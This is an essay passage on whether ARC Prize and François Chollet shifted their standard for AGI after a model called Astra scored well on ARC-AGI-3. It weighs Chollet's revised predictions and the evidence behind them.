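When ARC Prize previewed the games in 2025, The Decoder quoted the organization on the gap between people and machines: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." By this standard, AGI requires closing the gap, but closing it might not be enough. When the full test came out in March 2026, Semafor reported Chollet as saying that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI.

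Scores then improved rapidly, and ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described it as the best model the organization had tested. ARC Prize also said that Astra wasn't AGI, and recalled its warning at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet had made the same point in December 2024, when he praised o3 but denied that passing ARC-AGI amounted to AGI.

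The complaint has some basis in how ARC Prize presented the test. Semafor reports that the foundation claimed ARC-AGI-3 would warn people when true AGI arrived, so a reader could fairly expect a score of 99.9% to trigger that warning. ARC Prize could reply that a warning system is useful even if it sometimes gives false alarms, but it would have helped if the foundation had said more prominently how often to expect them.

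A commenter in an online discussion of OpenAI's launch post quotes Chollet as saying that, when the test came out, he expected a frontier model to saturate it "in about a year", depending on how much developers targeted it. Astra took six months, so he concluded that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. Pixel Magazine reports that he also now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

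Unlike a sceptic who changes the standard each time a model meets it, Chollet made a prediction that could fail, admitted that he was wrong about the speed of progress, and changed his mind to fit the evidence.

How far he should have changed it is less clear. Taking six months instead of twelve is evidence about one test, and the remaining obstacles to AGI may not be overcome at the same rate. If OpenAI trained Astra heavily on similar games, he had already allowed for part of the speed in his condition about targeting, and the case for an earlier AGI is weaker, as in the Bayes example. The harness also matters, because Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which was far from saturation.

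Chollet has changed his view of how to reach AGI more than his view of how to test for it. In October 2024 he still thought language models were badly suited to ARC's puzzles. Two months later he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown (quoted in Willison, 2024). In the abstract of a talk the following year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025).

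His criticism had narrowed from language models in general to the stage of training in which they learn to predict text. That could be the kind of retreat the essay describes. It could also be a sensible correction, if o3 really had added the kind of search he was asking for.

A revised view is easier to trust when it leads to a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong. ARC Prize's forecast about action efficiency was such a prediction, and ARC Prize reported prominently that Astra had proved it wrong. Besides open-ended innovation, ARC Prize is now considering tests of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. Chollet wrote in 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, releasing a harder test after each success is how one looks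 for such tasks. But open-ended innovation is not easy for most people, so a model's failure at it would not mean the same thing as a failure at the games.
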